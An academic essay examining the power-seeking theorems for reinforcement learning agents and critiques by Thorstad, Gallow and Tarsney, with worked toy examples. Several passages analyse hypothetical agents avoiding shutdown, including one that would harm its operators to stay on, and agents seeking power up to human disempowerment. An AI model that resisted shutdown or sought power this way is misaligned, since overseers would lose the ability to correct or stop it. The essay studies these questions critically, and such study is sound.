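The main example has eight states. An agent at a start state can go left, go right or shut down. Shutting down takes it to a terminal state, off. Going left or right takes it to the entrance of a room, from which it can't return to the start. From the entrance it moves to one of two spots, upper or lower, and can then go back and forth between them. It can also stay at either spot in the right room, but only at the lower one in the left room. The upper left spot therefore resembles the store room that the desk robot could visit but not stay in.

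Suppose an average-optimal agent has independent uniform rewards. The right room is worth the better of its two spots. The left room is worth either the lower spot's reward or the average of the two spots, whichever is higher. Integrating over the possible rewards gives these figures:

| Action | POWER of the state it leads to | Share of reward functions that make it optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Go right | 0.67 | 0.47 |
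| Go left | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Shut down | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The exact shares depend on the uniform distribution. The advantage of right over left does not, and the proof shows why.

### Swapping the rewards

The proof uses the same relation between lists of options that determined the quiz answer. A set X of visit distributions contains a copy of another set X′ if φ·X′ ⊆ X for some relabelling φ that swaps some states in pairs and leaves the rest unchanged.

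In the example, φ swaps the two entrances, the two upper spots and the two lower spots. The left room allows four distinct visit distributions, and φ turns each of them into one that the right room allows. The right room allows six, so two are left over. In one, the agent goes straight to the upper spot and stays there. In the other, it spends one step at the lower spot first. The right room's distributions therefore contain a copy of the left room's, but not vice versa.

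Now take any reward function R that makes going left strictly best, and let R′ be the same function with its rewards swapped according to φ. The value of a plan is the sum of its weights times the rewards, so relabelling both the plan and the rewards leaves the value unchanged. Every left plan has a copy on the right, so going right under R′ is worth at least as much as going left was under R. Each left plan is also worth under R′ exactly what its right-hand copy was worth under R, so going left under R′ is worth no more than going right was under R. Writing V for the value of the best plan after each move, we get

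V_R′(left) ≤ V_R(right) < V_R(left) ≤ V_R′(right)

Shutting down has the same value under both functions, because φ doesn't move the off state. Going right is therefore strictly best under R′. Since φ is its own inverse, it never maps two different reward functions to the same one, so at least as many rearrangements favour right as favour left.

Suppose the reward is 8 at the lower left spot, 5 at the upper right, 3 at the lower right and 0 in every other state. An average-optimal agent goes left and collects 8 a step. After the swap, the reward is 8 at the lower right spot, 5 at the upper left and 3 at the lower left. The right room now yields 8 a step and the left room only 4, the average of 5 and 3.

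For some reward functions, going right is optimal both before and after the swap. Suppose the upper right spot gives a reward of 10, the lower left 6 and the others nothing, so the agent goes right. The swap moves the 10 to the upper left spot and the 6 to the right room. The agent can't stay in the upper left spot, so the left room now gives an average of 5 a step, and the agent still goes right to get 6. Because of such cases, going right is optimal more often than going left, rather than equally often.

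### Results that hold at every discount rate

Let F(s) be the set of visit distributions available from state s, and let F_nd(s) be the same set without the dominated ones. F(s | a) contains only the distributions of policies that take action a at s. "X ≥most Y" means that X is at least as large as Y for most reward functions, in the counting sense given earlier.

Proposition 6.6 compares two states. If F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′), then

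POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ from 0 to 1

If F_nd(s) has an entry outside the copy, the reverse inequality fails for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. The entrance to the right room therefore tends to have more POWER than the entrance to the left room. The proposition is only about the POWER of two positions, not which one an agent would choose, so it needs no condition about other routes or returning.

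Proposition 6.9, familiar from the quiz and the door, compares two actions, a and a′, available at the same state s. Write REACH(s, a) for the states that the agent might reach after taking a at s. If F(s | a) contains a copy of F(s | a′), then for every γ from 0 to 1:

- E[POWER after a] ≥most E[POWER after a′], if s is not in REACH(s, a′).
- P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal), if the agent can reach the states in REACH(s, a) and REACH(s, a′) only by taking a, a′ or an equivalent action at s.

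The first condition rules out returning to s after a′. An agent that could return could then take a, so it would have plans that F(s | a′) leaves out. Comparing the lists would then understate its POWER.

The condition for optimality rules out a third route to the same places. Suppose the start state also had a door leading directly to the lower right spot. In the numerical example, the swap made that spot the best place to be, so an agent with a discount rate below 1 would use the direct door and skip the entrance, which gives no reward. Going right would no longer be optimal, even though the best spot is in the right room.

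The definition of F(s | a) also contains a no-return restriction. Because policies are stationary, each one in F(s | a) takes a every time the agent is at s. Suppose an agent stands in a yard. It can go into a shed and come back, or go through a one-way gate into a lane and from there to a field. It can stay in any of the four places. An agent in the shed can still reach all four places, while one in the lane can reach only two. With uniform rewards at γ = 1, the shed has POWER of 4/5 and the lane 2/3. But the agent is more likely to go through the gate, which it does if either the lane or the field is best (half the time), than into the shed, which it does only if the shed is best (a quarter of the time).

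The proposition's premise fails here, so it doesn't give a wrong answer. The list for going into the shed contains only two plans, staying there and shuttling between the shed and the yard. At discount rates strictly between 0 and 1, no relabelling turns either plan into a walk through the lane followed by a stay in the field. Comparing only the places reachable after each move would not have shown this.

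For the same range of discount rates, the proposition also fails to rank either room above shutting down. A choice between only the right room and shutting down is the same as the door problem, with the entrance in place of the hall. Thorstad's presentation of the example extends the ranking to shutdown at every discount rate, but this requires an agent that can also wait in the entrance.

### Results for the long run

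At γ = 1 the step in the entrance no longer counts, and recurrent state distributions replace visit distributions. RSD(s) is the set of recurrent state distributions available from s, and RSD_nd(s) leaves out those that are never strictly best. By Proposition 6.12, the counterpart of Proposition 6.6, if RSD(s) contains a copy of RSD_nd(s′), then POWER(s, 1) ≥most POWER(s′, 1). From off, the agent has only one recurrent distribution, in which it spends all its time in a single state. Each room contains a copy of this distribution because it has a spot where the agent can stay, so both rooms tend to have more POWER than off.

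Theorem 6.13 is about where an agent ends up. Let D and D′ be two sets of recurrent distributions available from s, and let P(D) be the probability that some average-optimal policy ends up in D. Then P(D) ≥most P(D′) if D contains a copy of D′ and no other member of RSD_nd(s) gives weight to any state visited by D or D′.

This disjointness condition serves the same purpose as the ban on third routes. Suppose we want to compare staying at the lower left spot with staying at the lower right one. The agent could also alternate between the two left spots. That plan visits the lower left spot too, so swapping the rewards of the lower spots would also change its value. The theorem applies if D′ contains everything the agent can do in the left room and D contains everything it can do in the right room.

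Corollary 6.14, the result about the idling robot, is the easiest to apply. Let x be a 1-cycle that the agent can reach from s, and suppose it can also reach at least one other 1-cycle. Then

P(RSD(s) without x) ≥most P(x alone)

and the reverse fails if there is a third 1-cycle. The symmetry comes for free, because we can always swap two single states. So does disjointness, because x and everything else together make up the whole of RSD(s), and nothing remains that could share a state with them.

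| Result | γ | Symmetry required | Disjoint outcomes | No return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6, POWER of states | 0 to 1 | F(s) contains a copy of F_nd(s′) | Not required | Not required |
| 6.9, POWER after actions | 0 to 1 | List for a contains a copy of the list for a′ | Not required | No way back to s after a′ |
| 6.9, optimal actions | 0 to 1 | Same | No third route to the states beyond a and a′ | Each list repeats its own action at s |
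| 6.12, POWER of states | 1 | RSD(s) contains a copy of RSD_nd(s′) | Not required | Not required |
| 6.13, where agents end up | 1 | D contains a copy of D′ | Other useful distributions share no state with D or D′ | Not required |
| 6.14, where agents end up | 1 | Two reachable 1-cycles | Automatic | Not required |

The last three rows describe a limit that no discounting agent reaches. For any one reward function, the limit is still a good guide to some discount rates below 1. In the early drafts, which cover deterministic environments, Turner and colleagues proved that the ranking of two visit distributions by value can reverse at most 2|S| − 2 times as γ rises, where |S| is the number of states. In the eight-state example, the ranking of any pair settles after at most 14 reversals. But no single rate below 1 is high enough for every reward function. If one path gives a reward of x on the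 next step and another gives 1 a step later, an agent takes the first path whenever x is between γ and 1.

### The ghost on the left

The published paper applies the corollary to Pac-Man. The player stands next to a ghost and will die if it moves left. Turner and colleagues keep the game's rules but drop its score, so that any reward function over the game's states is allowed. When a ghost kills the player, the game enters a terminal "game over" state that shows the final configuration. The player can still reach thousands of recurrent distributions, many of them 1-cycles, by moving in other directions. The corollary therefore implies that average-optimal policies tend not to go left.

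The formal guarantee is only that at least half of the rearrangements favour the other directions, but a direct count gives a stronger result. Suppose the player can reach 1,000 terminal states by going in those directions. Immediate death brings the total to 1,001, and each of these states gets the highest reward equally often over all rearrangements of a reward function. So dying at once is strictly best in at most one rearrangement in 1,001, and longer cycles can only lower that share.

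Most of these other end states are also deaths, in different places or with different numbers of dots left on the screen. An agent may avoid the ghost because it prefers to die later in a particular corner. If every death led to the same blank screen, all deaths would be one outcome, and the tendency to avoid the ghost would depend on the cycles in which Pac-Man stays alive. Without such cycles, every policy would end on the blank screen and the theorem would give no ranking.

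Avoiding the ghost follows from the corollary only because death is terminal, like the room without exits. Suppose that in the two-room example, engineers always offer to restart the machine after it shuts down, and that it then starts up in the entrance to the right room. Off is still a 1-cycle, and with uniform rewards the machine still ends up there for 24% of reward functions. But for 71% of them, an average-optimal policy can now begin by shutting down, because going to the right room through off loses nothing in the long run. The corollary holds in both versions, but it implies that the machine tends to avoid shutdown only in the version without a restart.

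### How the claims changed

Turner and colleagues made bolder claims in drafts they circulated in 2019 and 2020 under the title "Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power". In one, they quote an article by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argued that AI never had to evolve and so has no survival instinct that could make it want to dominate. They reply with an example from a standard AI textbook, a grid of eleven cells in which the agent can stay in any cell and one terminal cell is undesirable. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, ten elevenths of farsighted agents avoid that cell. They conclude that avoiding shutdown is instrumentally convergent in any MDP that represents a real-world task and has a shutdown state.

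Another draft ends by suggesting that most reinforcement learning agents acting in the real world would have farsighted optimal policies that seek power, and asks what will happen if people succeed in building them. The published abstract presents the sceptics' point more neutrally, saying that reinforcement learning agents need not have humanlike instincts, and offers the theory to clarify the discussion. The published paper gives sufficient conditions that many environments meet, but no longer claims that every task with a shutdown state meets them. It also only conjectures that optimal agents tend to gather resources at others' expense, which the drafts stated as a belief.

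The mathematics became more general over the same period. The drafts stated that they could prove little of interest without assuming identically distributed rewards, since a suitably chosen distribution could make any part of an environment attractive. Counting rearrangements removed the need for that assumption and allowed random transitions, but it weakened the guarantee from shares such as ten elevenths to "at least half".

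### Rearrangements and designers

Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote that weights every rearrangement equally, but a designer's preference for one of them can easily outweigh the result. Suppose the designer of the machine with two rooms wants it to shut down when asked. With probability 0.9 the designer writes a reward function that gives 1 for being off and 0 for everything else, and with probability 0.1 the rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. An average-optimal machine then shuts down at least 92% of the time. The theorem still holds, because it covers this distribution together with all its rearrangements. There are eight versions, one for each state that could get the special reward, and in four of them the machine nearly always enters a room. But the designer wrote the version that rewards being off, so the others have no effect on this machine.

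Thorstad calls this problem the motivational inertness of involution (an involution is a relabelling like φ). His example is an agent that values being off at 3, each left-hand spot at 2 and each right-hand spot at 1. Most rearrangements of these values would make the agent avoid shutdown, but it maximises its actual values. The number of such rearrangements matters for its behaviour only if it could easily have had those other values, and Thorstad doubts that this is true of intelligent agents trained with reasonable care. A person who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 could not easily have had these values the other way round. If blackmail and murder are added to the possible acts, helping is best in only a quarter of the rearrangements instead of half, but the person is hardly more likely to turn criminal.

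This is a sound objection to reading the count as a forecast. Even if people, or training, prefer simple goals, those goals need not be safe, because the swap itself is simple. Any program that computes a reward function favouring shutdown can be modified by adding an instruction to exchange the rewards of two sets of states. If the instruction is *k* bits long and each extra bit halves a goal's probability, the swapped goal is at least 2^−*k* times as probable as the original. A preference for simplicity can therefore change the balance between the two goals only by a limited factor, and it need not favour shutdown.

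A better reply for the defenders is that the rewards designers actually choose may favour avoiding shutdown. In their drafts, Turner and colleagues suspected that power-seeking is also common among plausible goals, and gave the example of an agent that gets a reward each time it cleans a room. Such an agent gets nothing while it is off, so avoiding the off state is optimal whenever there is more cleaning to do, unless somebody adds a reward for complying with a request to shut down. The same is true of Pac-Man's ordinary score. This argument requires only a task that continues and an off state that ends it for good, so it doesn't depend on symmetry or on counting rearrangements.

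The count does help shift the burden of proof. The drafts concluded that designers should have a specific reason to believe that their intended reward function won't lead to a bad outcome. This is fair, since the theorems refute the idea that an agent with an arbitrary goal would be indifferent to shutdown. Thorstad thinks such reasons are available, because language models understand morality and instructions much better than the simple agents in classic examples of misbehaviour. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. But an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do in a long task where the harmful step would help it reach its goal. In their work on retargetability, Turner and Tadepalli examined whether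 learning procedures treat a goal and its rearrangements alike.

### Dreamland

The theorems also rely on counting states, and Thorstad constructs an environment to show how much this matters. He replaces the off state with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two Dreamland states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. These states represent harmless internal processes such as counting sheep.

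If the agent can also stay in each state, Dreamland needs only three states to contain a copy of the right room's list, with one state serving as the entrance. By Proposition 6.9, entering Dreamland then ranks above entering either room at every discount rate. With uniform rewards and an average-optimal agent, the share of reward functions that favour leaving the world for good rises from 24% with a single off state to 49% with three Dreamland states and 76% with ten.

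Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the result describes real agents, engineers can remove the danger by offering every machine a Dreamland, so the threat would not last. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep are alike and value them equally, Dreamland is really one outcome and the share returns to 24%. But then we can't infer much from counting states, which the original argument about shutdown also relied on.

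The defenders can accept the second option and count only outcomes that goals distinguish. A machine that stays in the world can affect many things that people or machines might care about, such as how clean a room is or who wins an election. Inside Dreamland it can affect only which sheep it counts. Most goals about the world would then still favour avoiding both Dreamland and an ordinary off switch, and a cleaning robot would ignore Dreamland however many states it had. But the theorems would then need a prior judgement about which differences between states matter, and the 2021 paper takes the list of states as given.

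### Useful, pursued and catastrophic

Even a secure result about shutdown would leave a gap between the theorems and the fear that AI systems will take over. Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would raise the chance of success for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
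- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

Bostrom originally moved from the first claim to the second. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent has many goals, and something that serves one of them may set back the others too much.

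Within the model, the theorems do bridge the gap between the first two claims. An MDP's reward function represents everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, so an action is optimal only if it is best after weighing all of that. If Proposition 6.9 or Theorem 6.13 ranks one action above another, then taking the higher-ranked action is better overall under most complete sets of values, not just useful for some part of them. This reply has the same limits as the count itself, which gives a set of values with ordinary human scruples no more weight than any of its rearrangements.

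The same point answers part of Thorstad's 2024 paper, which raises two further objections. The first, the wise fool problem, is that the theorems portray agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to grasp the reasons against it, since reinforcement learning captures only part of human thought. The second is that the theorems consider agents with little moral understanding or motivation. But an MDP describes an agent's choices and their results, not the reasoning behind them. A morally motivated agent is one whose reward function penalises harm, and the theorems include such agents, though they are a minority in the count. Both objections then come down to whether designers can reliably produce such reward functions, and the mathematics doesn't bear on that.

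The step to the third claim is much harder to defend. Thorstad notes that avoiding shutdown belongs to a later stage of the usual argument, where it answers the objection that people could switch off a machine that was trying to disempower them. Avoiding shutdown doesn't show that machines would try to disempower people. Seeking POWER doesn't show this either, because an agent that wants to be in the best position to help humanity, drink green tea or save the whales also seeks it. The argument still needs the conjecture about gathering resources. Thorstad cites the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, who also finds some bias towards preserving options but argues that disempowering humans might close options off, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

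The long-run theorems are a poor guide to how much harm an agent would accept, because a single step has no weight in a long-run average. Suppose a machine earns 0.1 on each step while it is on and nothing once it is off. Its operators are about to switch it off, and it can prevent this only by passing through one state with a reward of −*c*, representing harm to them. Resisting is optimal if *c* is less than 0.1γ/(1 − γ), which is 9.9 at γ = 0.99 and 99.9 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 1 the machine resists however large *c* is. One of the drafts claimed that ten elevenths of farsighted agents would act to prevent shutdown no matter how complex the action, and that claim also comes from giving single steps no weight.

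If the harm is permanent, an average-optimal machine can take it into account. If harming the operators lowers the machine's reward by *p* on every later step, because they stay harmed, the machine resists only if *p* is below 0.1. The outcome depends on how much weight the machine gives the harm compared with what it gains by staying on. Thorstad argues that an agent could get this comparison disastrously wrong by placing far too little disvalue on human disempowerment, or by valuing some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh the disvalue. He thinks slight misalignment is likely, but that nobody has shown misalignment on this scale to be likely. Symmetries of the environment can't show this, because they don't determine how large a reward or penalty a designer or training process would attach to human disempowerment.

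## When options are unequal or left to chance

The relabellings behind the 2021 theorems work because each option in the smaller room has an exact counterpart in the larger one. Options often lack such counterparts, especially when some depend on chance. Turner and colleagues allow random transitions, but they note that irregular randomness can make the symmetry in Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy. Without that symmetry, counting the states that each action might reach can mislead.

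### One sure state against a coin flip

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left always leads to x, and going right leads to y or z, each with probability 1/2. All three states are terminal, and their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

Going right can lead to twice as many states, but after either move the agent has nothing left to decide. Each terminal state has POWER of 1/2. An action's POWER is averaged over the states it may lead to, so going right gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2, the same as going left.

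Going right is optimal when (y + z)/2 > x. Replacing every reward *r* with 1 − *r* reverses this inequality and leaves the uniform distribution unchanged, so each action is optimal with probability 1/2.

Neither action is better for most reward functions, because skewed rewards can favour either side. If one end state is worth 1 and the others 0, going right is better in two of the three arrangements, because two of the three end states are on the right. If one end state is worth 0 and the others 1, going left is better in two of the three, because the coin flip on the right may lead to the state worth 0.

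Gallow proves a general version in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He assumes that an agent's utilities for different outcomes are random and independent, with the same mean, and that each is distributed symmetrically about that mean. Under these assumptions, any two acts are equally likely to be the better one, however they spread their probabilities over outcomes (Proposition 3). The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of the outcomes' utilities. The weights add up to zero, so the sum is as likely to be positive as negative.

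### Two sure states against two coin flips

Suppose each action leads to a hall with a further choice. In the left hall the agent chooses between two terminal states, a and b. In the right hall it chooses between two coins, one landing on c or d and the other on e or f, and must choose before seeing how the coin lands. The right hall therefore has four possible terminal states, twice as many as the left.

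The left hall has POWER of 2/3, the mean of the better of two draws. In the right hall, each coin is worth the average of two uniform rewards. That average falls below *t* with probability F(t), which is 2t² for *t* up to 1/2 and 1 − 2(1 − t)² above it. The better of the two averages falls below *t* with probability F(t)², so its mean is

1 − ∫ F(t)² dt = 1 − 23/60 = 37/60

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This is about 0.62, so the left hall has more POWER at every discount rate above 0 and below 1.

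An average-optimal agent goes right if the better coin, with value T, beats both a and b. For a given value *t*, this has probability t². The probability that going right is optimal is therefore

E[T²] = 1 − ∫ 2t F(t)² dt = 1 − 71/120 = 49/120

or about 41%. Averaging two rewards pulls the result towards the middle, and a choice between two middling prospects is worth less than a choice between two outcomes that may be very good or very bad.

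The theorems don't rank these two lists of options. The option "end in a" puts a weight of 1 on one state, while a coin flip puts 1/2 on each of two states. Relabelling the states moves the weights without changing their sizes, so neither list contains a copy of the other.

A better proof would not give a general ranking of left and right, because which one is better more often depends on the kind of reward function. If one end state has reward 1 and the other five have 0, going right is better in four of the six arrangements and going left in two. If three end states have reward 1 and three have 0, going left is better in 12 of the 20 arrangements, going right is better in 4, and the other 4 are ties. Both majorities remain if the rewards can also be placed on the start and the halls.

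The theorems can still apply when outcomes are random, but the probabilities must match exactly. An agent that alternates forever between two states has the same recurrent distribution as one that flips a fair coin between two terminal states, and the theorems treat the two alike. But if one action leads to a 50:50 lottery over two states, and another leads to a choice between two 51:49 lotteries over different states, the theorems don't apply, because no relabelling of states turns 50:50 into 51:49. With uniform rewards, the second action is still better about two-thirds of the time. Turner and colleagues leave such "almost similar" sets to future work.

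We can also treat the example as one decision among four plans: a, b and the two coins. By Proposition 3, any two plans are equally likely to beat each other. But a and b are each the best of the four with probability 71/240, about 30%, and each coin with probability 49/240, about 20%. Gallow proves that, when desires follow a normal distribution and no two acts share an outcome, acts that leave less to chance are more likely to be best. An act's expected utility has a standard deviation proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities, which is 1 for a sure outcome and about 0.71 for a fair coin. A wider spread makes an act more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst.

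### When POWER is a detour

Adding a third coin to the right hall, over two more states, raises the hall's POWER to 27/40, or 0.675, slightly above the left hall's 0.667. But going right is still optimal only 48% of the time. The better of a and b has a median reward of 0.71, but its mean is 0.667 because both are occasionally poor. The best of the three coins has a slightly higher mean but a lower median, 0.68. Going right becomes optimal more than half the time (52%) only with a fourth coin, when the right hall has eight end states and the left has two.

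The garden and hall from the first section show the same conflict without involving chance. Their figures match those in an appendix where Turner and colleagues show that seeking POWER can be a detour. Going north to the garden leads to more POWER than going northeast to the hall (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal with probability only 1/3. From the garden, the agent can settle everywhere it could settle from the hall, so at γ = 1 the garden has at least as much POWER under every distribution of rewards. This is much stronger than the theorems require, since they need the comparison to hold only for most distributions.

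The garden's advantage of 1/12 comes entirely from the third of reward functions that favour going north. When the garden is the best place to stay, having it available adds 1/4 to the reward per step on average, and 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. For the other two-thirds, the garden only delays the agent by a step, which reduces value very little when γ is just below 1. So the value of going north minus the value of going northeast has a positive mean and a slightly negative median.

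Turner and colleagues describe a kind of fork where the two measures agree at γ = 1. Its two actions must lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, and one set must contain a copy of the other. The coins fail the second condition, and the garden fails the first because an agent that goes north can still end up in the hall's rooms.

### Power as a set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney leaves out discounting and rewards along the way. His agent moves through a finite decision tree until it reaches one of at least three final outcomes. Some branchings are the agent's choices, and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. Each strategy gives a lottery, meaning a probability for each outcome. A position in the tree therefore offers a set of lotteries, and the agent picks the one with the highest expected utility.

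Tarsney draws his random agent's utility function from a distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and complete indifference has probability zero. Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the utilities to be independent or symmetric about their mean.

A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if, for every such distribution, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney tests four ways of ranking position A above position B.

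| A ranks above B if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| A's lotteries include all of B's and some others | strict |
| B's lotteries all lie in the interior of A's | absolute |
| A's lotteries include a relabelled copy of B's and some others | weak |
| a relabelled copy of B's lotteries lies in the interior of A's | strict |

When B's lotteries lie in the interior of the set available at A, an agent at A could start from any of them and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Unless the agent is indifferent among all the outcomes, some such shift makes it better off, so it always chooses A.

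The third ranking is only weakly convergent because the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would choose A anyway. In Tarsney's example, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so the lower position ranks higher. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up, agents with the opposite preference go down, and the two preferences are equally likely.

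Tarsney allows an agent to randomise, which makes it possible to rank some options that the 2021 theorems can't. An agent that can choose between a and b can also flip a fair coin between them, so its option set contains a relabelled copy of a fair coin flip between c and d. The choice therefore ranks above the flip, and if utilities are uniform, an agent prefers it with probability 17/24. The two halls remain unranked, because mixing a and b can't reproduce a choice between two coin flips over four states.

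The first result in the table holds only if the extra step carries no penalty. If only the final outcome counts in the garden example, a third of agents strictly prefer to go north and the others are indifferent. Tarsney's indifferent agents choose at random, so 2/3 of all agents go north. But if the extra step carries any penalty, the indifferent agents go northeast and the share falls to 1/3. The interior result still holds under small penalties, because every agent with a preference gains something from the larger set and will accept some penalty to get it. How large a penalty it will accept depends on its utilities.

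### Why no measure of power ranks everything

Each of the four rankings leaves many pairs of positions unranked. POWER is a number, so it ranks any two positions, but it doesn't reliably predict which one an agent will choose. Tarsney proves that this trade-off is unavoidable, because no ranking that covers every pair of positions can be weakly convergent and also strictly convergent wherever it places one position strictly above another.

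His proof uses two positions with the same *n* outcomes. At one, the agent can eliminate an outcome of its choice, and the others become equally likely. At the other, it can boost an outcome of its choice to a probability of 3/(n + 2), leaving each of the others with 1/(n + 2). With four outcomes, the results are:

| Utilities of the four outcomes | Eliminate one | Boost one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
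| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Either type can make up nearly all of a distribution that meets Tarsney's three conditions, so any ranking of the two positions will be wrong for some such distribution.

With four outcomes, eliminating is better exactly when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest together. This happens half the time when utilities are uniformly distributed. Which side is better in the coin examples also depends on the utilities. When only one end state is good, most arrangements favour the side with more states. Most favour the side with sure outcomes when one of the three states is bad in the first example, or three of the six in the second. Symmetry between outcomes doesn't settle such cases because the answer depends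 on how an agent's utilities are distributed, and we can't tell that without knowing something about how its goals arose.

### Near-absolute power

Tarsney thinks the gaps matter less for an agent that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent could choose any possible lottery, including those available from any other position. Expected utility changes continuously as the set of lotteries changes, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If future AI agents have a good chance of gaining such power, most will be tempted to try, unless their other prospects are already very good or the attempt would require large sacrifices. If they live among many competing powers, as people do now, Tarsney expects us to learn relatively little about their behaviour from instrumental convergence.

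These exceptions could be large. Tarsney leaves open how often a random agent would accept a risky attempt, but a simple case is easy to work out. Suppose there are very many outcomes, with independent utilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An attempt gives the agent absolute power with probability *q* and its worst outcome otherwise. An agent that doesn't try can choose among *k* ordinary outcomes. The attempt is worth about *q*, so it beats all *k* alternatives with probability of about q^k. At *q* = 0.9, about 90% of agents would try if they had one alternative, and about 35% if they had ten. At *q* = 0.5 with ten alternatives, about one agent in a thousand would try. Absolute power is the best position to hold, but whether an agent should try for it depends on its chance of success and the options it already has.

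Power in this sense also need not come at anyone else's expense. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects power to come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer, but he doesn't prove it.

### Gallow's three biases and the replies

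Gallow asks whether Sia, a superintelligent agent with random desires, would pursue the means on Bostrom's list. Besides the bias towards leaving less to chance, he finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize each day, and the game ends when she takes one. With five prizes and independent, identically distributed desires, she waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because the first prize has only a 1/5 chance of being her favourite.

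This differs from a bias towards survival. Gallow imagines that Sia can stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and face the same choice again if she lives. Under Proposition 3, she would play half the time if there were only one round, because her death counts as an outcome like any other. Further rounds add choices that she can reach only by playing, so she becomes more likely to play than to stay safe.

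The remaining bias is towards preserving desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make her choose the first. Keeping them leaves two possible results instead of one, so it is better with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that abandons a goal is not failing to take the means to a goal it still has. Gallow's calculation can still hold if Sia judges the change by the desires she has when she makes it, as she does in his model.

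Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement, technology or resources, and concludes that the thesis is mostly false. Tarsney sees more support for a bias towards survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and if a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does. Gallow's Sia may care whether she is dead or idle, so for her these are different outcomes. This disagreement concerns choices with no further decisions after them. If surviving leads to more decisions than dying, as it usually would, Gallow's second bias also favours survival.

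The two disagree more sharply about cognitive enhancement. Gallow suggests that it leaves more to chance, since Sia can't predict what she will choose once she is cleverer. But suppose two closed boxes hold prizes y and z, and she may take one. Picking blindly gives her an expected utility of 1/2 if utilities are uniform, while looking first lets her take the better prize, worth 2/3 on average. An observer who doesn't know her desires would consider y and z equally likely either way, but only the blind pick leaves the result to chance. Tarsney generalises this by noting that an agent can always ignore free information, so having it never removes a lottery from the agent's options. Gallow's doubt has more force when enhancement uses up resources or might change what Sia wants.

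Gallow also objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost, it is valuable only in the sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that his rankings don't refer to the agent's own ends, and that they have consequences for behaviour, since an agent will take some risk to reach a position that is better in the interior sense. This answers the objection, but Tarsney concedes that one real option is rarely better than another in that sense.

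Gallow stresses that a bias towards an act makes it more likely, but not necessarily likely. People asked for a number up to a billion favour round ones, but any particular round number is still unlikely. Tarsney replies that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. In a decision among *n* acts that share no outcomes, Gallow's Proposition 5 gives each act a chance of at least 1/2^(n−1). That minimum is 25% for three acts but less than 0.2% for ten, so the guarantee is alarming only if Sia has few alternatives. All these figures also assume random desires, and Thorstad takes Gallow's results to mean that an argument for dangerous power-seeking needs more substantive assumptions about the agents.

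## States that record the whole history

Gallow and Tarsney both start from a fixed list of outcomes, just as Turner and colleagues start from a fixed list of states. In Dreamland, splitting one harmless state into many reversed the count, so the result can depend heavily on that list. In the extreme case, each state includes a record of everything the agent has done. No two paths then lead to the same state, and every move is an option-closing transition, because the agent can never return to a state in which it hasn't made that move.

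Modellers often put some history into the state, because many natural descriptions leave out something that affects the next state and so aren't Markov. For example, one photograph of a ball in flight doesn't show which way the ball is moving, but two successive photographs do. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* handles environments with several steps of memory by converting them into equivalent Markov ones. The conversion doesn't change what the agent can do, but it adds states that reward functions can depend on.

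### Ten presses of a button

Suppose a machine presses one of two buttons, left or right, on each of ten steps. A lamp turns red after a left press and green after a right press. If the state is only the lamp's colour, the machine can always get back to either colour, and both states have equal POWER, like the three rooms.

If the state is the list of presses so far, the environment is a tree. There are 2^10 = 1,024 complete lists, and 512 start with each button. If each complete list is a terminal state with an independent uniform reward, and γ = 1, then POWER is 1,024/1,025 before the first press and 512/513 after it, whichever button the machine chooses. Every press rules out half of the remaining lists, but neither button rules out more than the other.

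The tie still holds if γ < 1 or if incomplete lists are also rewarded. Swapping left and right in the first position of every list turns the plans that begin with one button into the plans that begin with the other. So for any reward function, equal numbers of rearrangements favour left and right.

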